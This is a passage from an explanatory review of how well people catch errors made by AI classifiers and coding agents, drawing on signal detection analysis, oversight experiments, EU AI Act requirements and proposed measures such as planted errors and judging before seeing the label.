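| d′ = 2, more suspicious (c = −0.5) | 47 | 293 | 14% |
| d′ = 2, less suspicious (c = 0.5) | 35 | 63 | 35% |
| d′ = 2.5, neutral (c = 0) | 45 | 100 | 31% |

The suspicious clinician catches the most errors, but raises about 31 more false alarms for each additional error caught. If a false alarm only means a 30-second second look, the extra 142 take 71 minutes, which is little time for finding four or five more cancers. If every rejected label leads to a biopsy, the extra false alarms are a much greater burden. The clinician with better sensitivity catches almost as many errors as the suspicious one, and catches more than the neutral one while raising about a third fewer false alarms.

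The same calculation works for Peters and Scharlau's participants, who accepted or rejected advice. Pooled across participants, those told to be sceptical rejected 56% of wrong advice and 15% of correct advice, which gives a d′ of 1.19. The others rejected 54% and 14%, which gives a d′ of 1.17. The criterion was 0.45 with the sceptical instruction and 0.49 without it, so both groups were somewhat reluctant to reject advice. The instruction made people very slightly more suspicious but left their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice almost unchanged.

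Peters and Scharlau used d′ differently, to measure how well people told the two categories of image apart. With advice, this d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, so the instruction had no overall benefit. On images with correct advice, the sceptical group improved less, by 1.4 instead of 1.5, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. On images with wrong advice, d′ fell by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference well within chance. Only the laboratory experiment with geometric forms showed the pattern the researchers had predicted.

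Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. Participants who trusted the advice more gained more from it when it was correct (r = 0.38) and lost more when it was wrong (r = −0.39). These correlations would fit with trust mainly reflecting how readily people follow advice, whatever its quality.

Attention could affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A clinician who examines an image for longer may take in more evidence, which would raise d′. A clinician who is just on edge after an error may reject more labels on the same evidence, which would shift the criterion. In the life-support simulation, some students checked every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so more checking does not guarantee a higher d′. Peters and colleagues (2026) also did not find a link between the drop in attentional capacity and how accurately people judged the labels, though they could not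 measure the drop precisely in individuals.

To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to record how people respond to right labels as well as wrong ones. Deng analysed only judgements of edited pictures, so some correct answers may have come from people who were quick to call any picture edited. That habit cannot explain why participants did better with implausible edits, because the same people judged plausible and implausible edits in mixed order. But it affects the overall share of edits missed, which would be lower among more suspicious people even if they noticed no more than anyone else.

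## What follows for people who must catch AI errors?

People who have seen an AI system fail do not reliably catch its next mistake, so oversight needs more than experience and good intentions. It may help to tell overseers where a system tends to go wrong, or to have them judge a case before they see the label. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from studies of decisions, visual search and programming, which did not measure attention to classifier errors.

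### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological tendency the article names. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

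These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its original date was 2 August 2026. The later date applies to medical devices, probably including a classifier for mammograms. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

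Article 14 sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch. It seems to rest on the assumption that people who understand a system's limits and know about automation bias will check more closely where checking matters most.

### One correct result after a failure

The direct evidence gives this assumption little support, since Peters and colleagues found that people split their attention evenly between rightly and wrongly labelled images. People in the life-support simulation did check more after a failure, but across the whole system, and some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

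*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a failure helps people catch the next error. In the study, 36 programmers completed six small tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

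Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty solutions. Overall, they fixed silent defects about equally often before (39%) and after (40%) encountering a visible defect in the same set of three tasks.

The timing may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they completed a task with correct code in between. This suggests that a failure makes people careful only briefly, but the second figure comes from six people. The two groups also total 13 fixed defects, whereas the overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test).

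In the life-support simulation, by contrast, a single early failure made students check more for two hours. This may be because they knew which instruments to read, so being careful only meant clicking on all of them. The programmers had to work out what might be wrong and how to test it, which is harder to keep up.

### General warnings

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to be sceptical did not make people better at telling wrong advice from right. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Peters links this result to the disclaimers on chatbots such as ChatGPT, which warn that AI can make mistakes. The comparison is loose, because his participants read one instruction before a long session, while a chatbot can show its disclaimer in every conversation. Repetition could make a warning more effective or teach people to ignore it.

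Some people also know that they should check but don't. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One admitted to accepting work without examining it and called this a problem of discipline, saying, "I do not think it is an awareness problem". A warning is unlikely to help this person much. It may even do harm if a company relies on it alone to deal with automation bias and gives overseers no more time to check.

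### Saying which items the system gets wrong

More specific information helps people decide where to focus their effort. Paaßen and colleagues argue that people who understand a system accurately should trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with other tasks. The learning experiments suggest that such information can redirect attention. In the search experiments by Li and colleagues, guidance helped only when it was based on where the items were.

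Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of images showing dense breasts and 1% of other images, and a clinician has time to double-check 400 of 1,000 images. If 400 of the images show dense breasts, they contain 40 of the 46 errors. Checking those 400 images would cover 87% of the errors, compared with about 40% for 400 images chosen at random.

The main burden is keeping the information up to date. If a software update reversed the two error rates, the same 400 images would contain only 4 of 64 errors, and the clinician would do worse than with random checks. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the classifier's errors, and overseers should also check some of the other images.

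### Practice with known failures

Overseers can also practise on cases where the system is known to have failed. In the earlier experiments with diagnostic aids, people who saw failures during training checked more thoroughly, but sometimes the extra checking covered only the function that had failed.

The programming study gives some further support. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, including any they had wrongly believed to be correct. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. The feedback may have helped, but so may the experience of three more tasks, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison. Participants' average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed, at 4.17 before the feedback and 4.09 after, so they did not become noticeably better at sensing when they had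 missed something.

Practice takes working time, and somebody has to collect realistic examples of failures. If they all show one kind of failure, people may get better at catching only that kind.

### Planting errors in the work

Airport security uses a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn afterwards which threats were fake. An employer could plant wrong labels among a classifier's output in the same way.

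The argument for planting errors is that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. If 5 of 1,000 labels are wrong, adding 20 planted errors would let the overseer see an error every 41 labels on average instead of every 200. The overseer could also get feedback on each planted error.

Planted errors could also just make people more suspicious, which would mean more false alarms. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, or look artificial, overseers may learn to find only those. A planted label on a real patient's image could also affect treatment if anyone forgot to remove it. Using copies of old cases whose outcome is known would reduce this risk.

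### Judging before seeing the label

Overseers often see the machine's answer first and only have to confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 18% covers only prisoners rated high-risk, while the 3.2% covers all ratings, so together the figures are weaker evidence that officials defer too much than they seem. Still, officials who just press a button to confirm a rating never have to form their own judgement.

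Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after judging for themselves. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three invented criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI gave erroneous assessments. About half the participants saw each assessment before judging the defendant, and the others judged first. Across both experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging for themselves.

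Two earlier studies that Agudo and colleagues describe also suggest that people do better when they judge before seeing the AI's answer. Green and Chen found that people were most accurate when they predicted a defendant's behaviour before seeing an algorithm's estimate, then answered again after seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though some still followed it.

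None of these studies measured attention. But judging first should also prevent the label from steering the eyes.

Requiring people to judge an image before they see the classifier's label takes extra time. If a clinician needs 60 seconds to read an image alone and 20 seconds to check a label, doing both takes 80 seconds, so the AI saves no time. People may also stick to their first answer when the machine is right. In another study that Agudo and colleagues describe, participants rarely changed their predictions after seeing those of a program that was right 68% of the time. It may make sense to require a first judgement only for kinds of image that the classifier often gets wrong, plus a random sample of the rest.

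### Marking uncertain cases

Many classifiers can estimate how likely each label is to be right, so they could mark the least certain ones. This helps only if the errors are concentrated among the marked labels. In *READY*, a study summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same level of reliability. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The summary gives no reason for it, but one system may have been better at indicating which of its answers needed review.

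Marks can also make people less careful with the labels left unmarked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the classifier marks 200 labels, which include 35 of the errors. A clinician who catches 60% of errors without marks would find 30. If the marks raise this to 80% for marked labels and change nothing else, the clinician finds 37. But if the clinician also starts skimming the unmarked labels and catches only 1 of the 15 errors there, the total falls to 29, one fewer than without marks. The classifier was also more confident about the errors it left unmarked, and people may find those hard to doubt.

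### Could attention be used to check the overseers?

An employer cannot use current measures of attention to find out whether an individual overseer is doing their job. Peters and colleagues needed 280 trials per person for each combination of labels, and even that was enough only for group averages.

The race formula gives an idea of how uncertain one person's results are. With 280 trials, the timings used in the experiment and a capacity of 107 Hz, the 95% range for a single person's w is about ±0.07. Someone who divides attention evenly (w = 0.5) could easily get an estimate of 0.44 or 0.56. Narrowing the range to ±0.02 would take about 3,700 trials, or about six hours at six seconds per trial.

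Capacity, C, is even harder to measure in one person. The estimated difference in a person's C between correct and wrong labels would be uncertain by about 45 Hz in each direction, while the average drop in the experiment was 6 Hz. The hierarchical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which would not help an employer who wants to know how a person differs from the group.

Even with more precise measurements, we would still not know what values of w and capacity to expect in a good overseer. Participants who had learned to recognise wrong labels had an average w of 0.50, and the drop in capacity was unrelated to how well they judged the labels. Peters and colleagues conclude that capacity could indicate healthy distrust only if further research replicates the drop and shows that it is useful.

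Eye tracking is quicker but has not solved the problem. In the programming study, smart glasses recorded participants' gaze. Across the whole sample, people's eyes came to rest less often when they fixed a silent defect (147 times per minute) than when they missed it (167 times). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, their eyes came to rest about 7 more times per minute during the task in which they succeeded. A manager who applied the overall pattern to individuals would have misjudged them.

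Time spent was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so a short time does not prove that a check was careless.

Monitoring gaze at work also raises a strong privacy objection. A gaze recording can show when someone is tired or distracted and what they read besides their work. Smart glasses with a camera film colleagues and, in a clinic, patients. Employees may feel unable to refuse, and an employer could later use the recordings for decisions unrelated to oversight. People who know their gaze is assessed may also learn to look at the right places without examining them.

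Planted errors would be a better check because they show whether a person catches errors, which is what the employer needs to know. They are still a form of surveillance, but they record only the work. They also take time to give a precise estimate. If someone catches 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The employer would also have to count false alarms.

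### From coloured shapes to real work

The participants in the direct experiments were students who had learned to sort simple shapes in a single session. An experienced radiologist may recognise a wrong label much faster, early enough for it to attract attention first. Skill seems to matter for catching errors. In the programming study, people who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while those who rated themselves as advanced fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

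Errors in real work may also be much rarer than in the experiment. A rare error could attract more attention, or people could have stopped looking by the time it appears.

Errors in text can be harder to spot than errors in image labels. A person can compare an image with its label at a glance if the rule is simple, but a wrong sentence in a report may look just like a right one, and an omission has no location on the page. Temporal-order judgements also need two separate items that can flicker, which a paragraph does not have.

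When a system acts over a long period, an overseer may see the result of an error long after it occurred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several ways this can happen. For example, a system may store a wrong result and reuse it later, or one error may affect several later steps. Close attention to the final output may then not be enough, because the overseer has to trace the problem back to where it began, which experiments with single images do not involve.

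*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. It describes most work on AI oversight as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or largely conceptual.

### Weak safeguard or badly designed job?

Strong recent results support the view that human oversight is a weak safeguard. Participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* accepted 45% of wrong advice in 2025, and in 2026 the programmers missed 61% of silent defects, mostly with high confidence. Yet many organisations depend on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. If reviewers miss errors without feeling any doubt, asking them to speak up when they are unsure will not help much.

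The more optimistic view is that oversight fails when people lack what they need to do it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), its effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Designers can influence all three, for instance with better failure detection and clearer displays. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that researchers have focused on people's thinking and on technical features but overlooked the design of the job. An overseer with too many cases and no authority to delay a decision may fail even if they understand the system well.

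The programming study also gives this view some support. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed visibly, and they fixed more silent defects when they were more skilled or had received feedback. Even in the second round, however, when they had just seen their own results, they missed nearly half of the silent defects. The study makes it plausible that better conditions improve oversight, but it did not compare a well-designed oversight job with an ordinary one. The evidence that people often miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that redesigning their work would prevent this.
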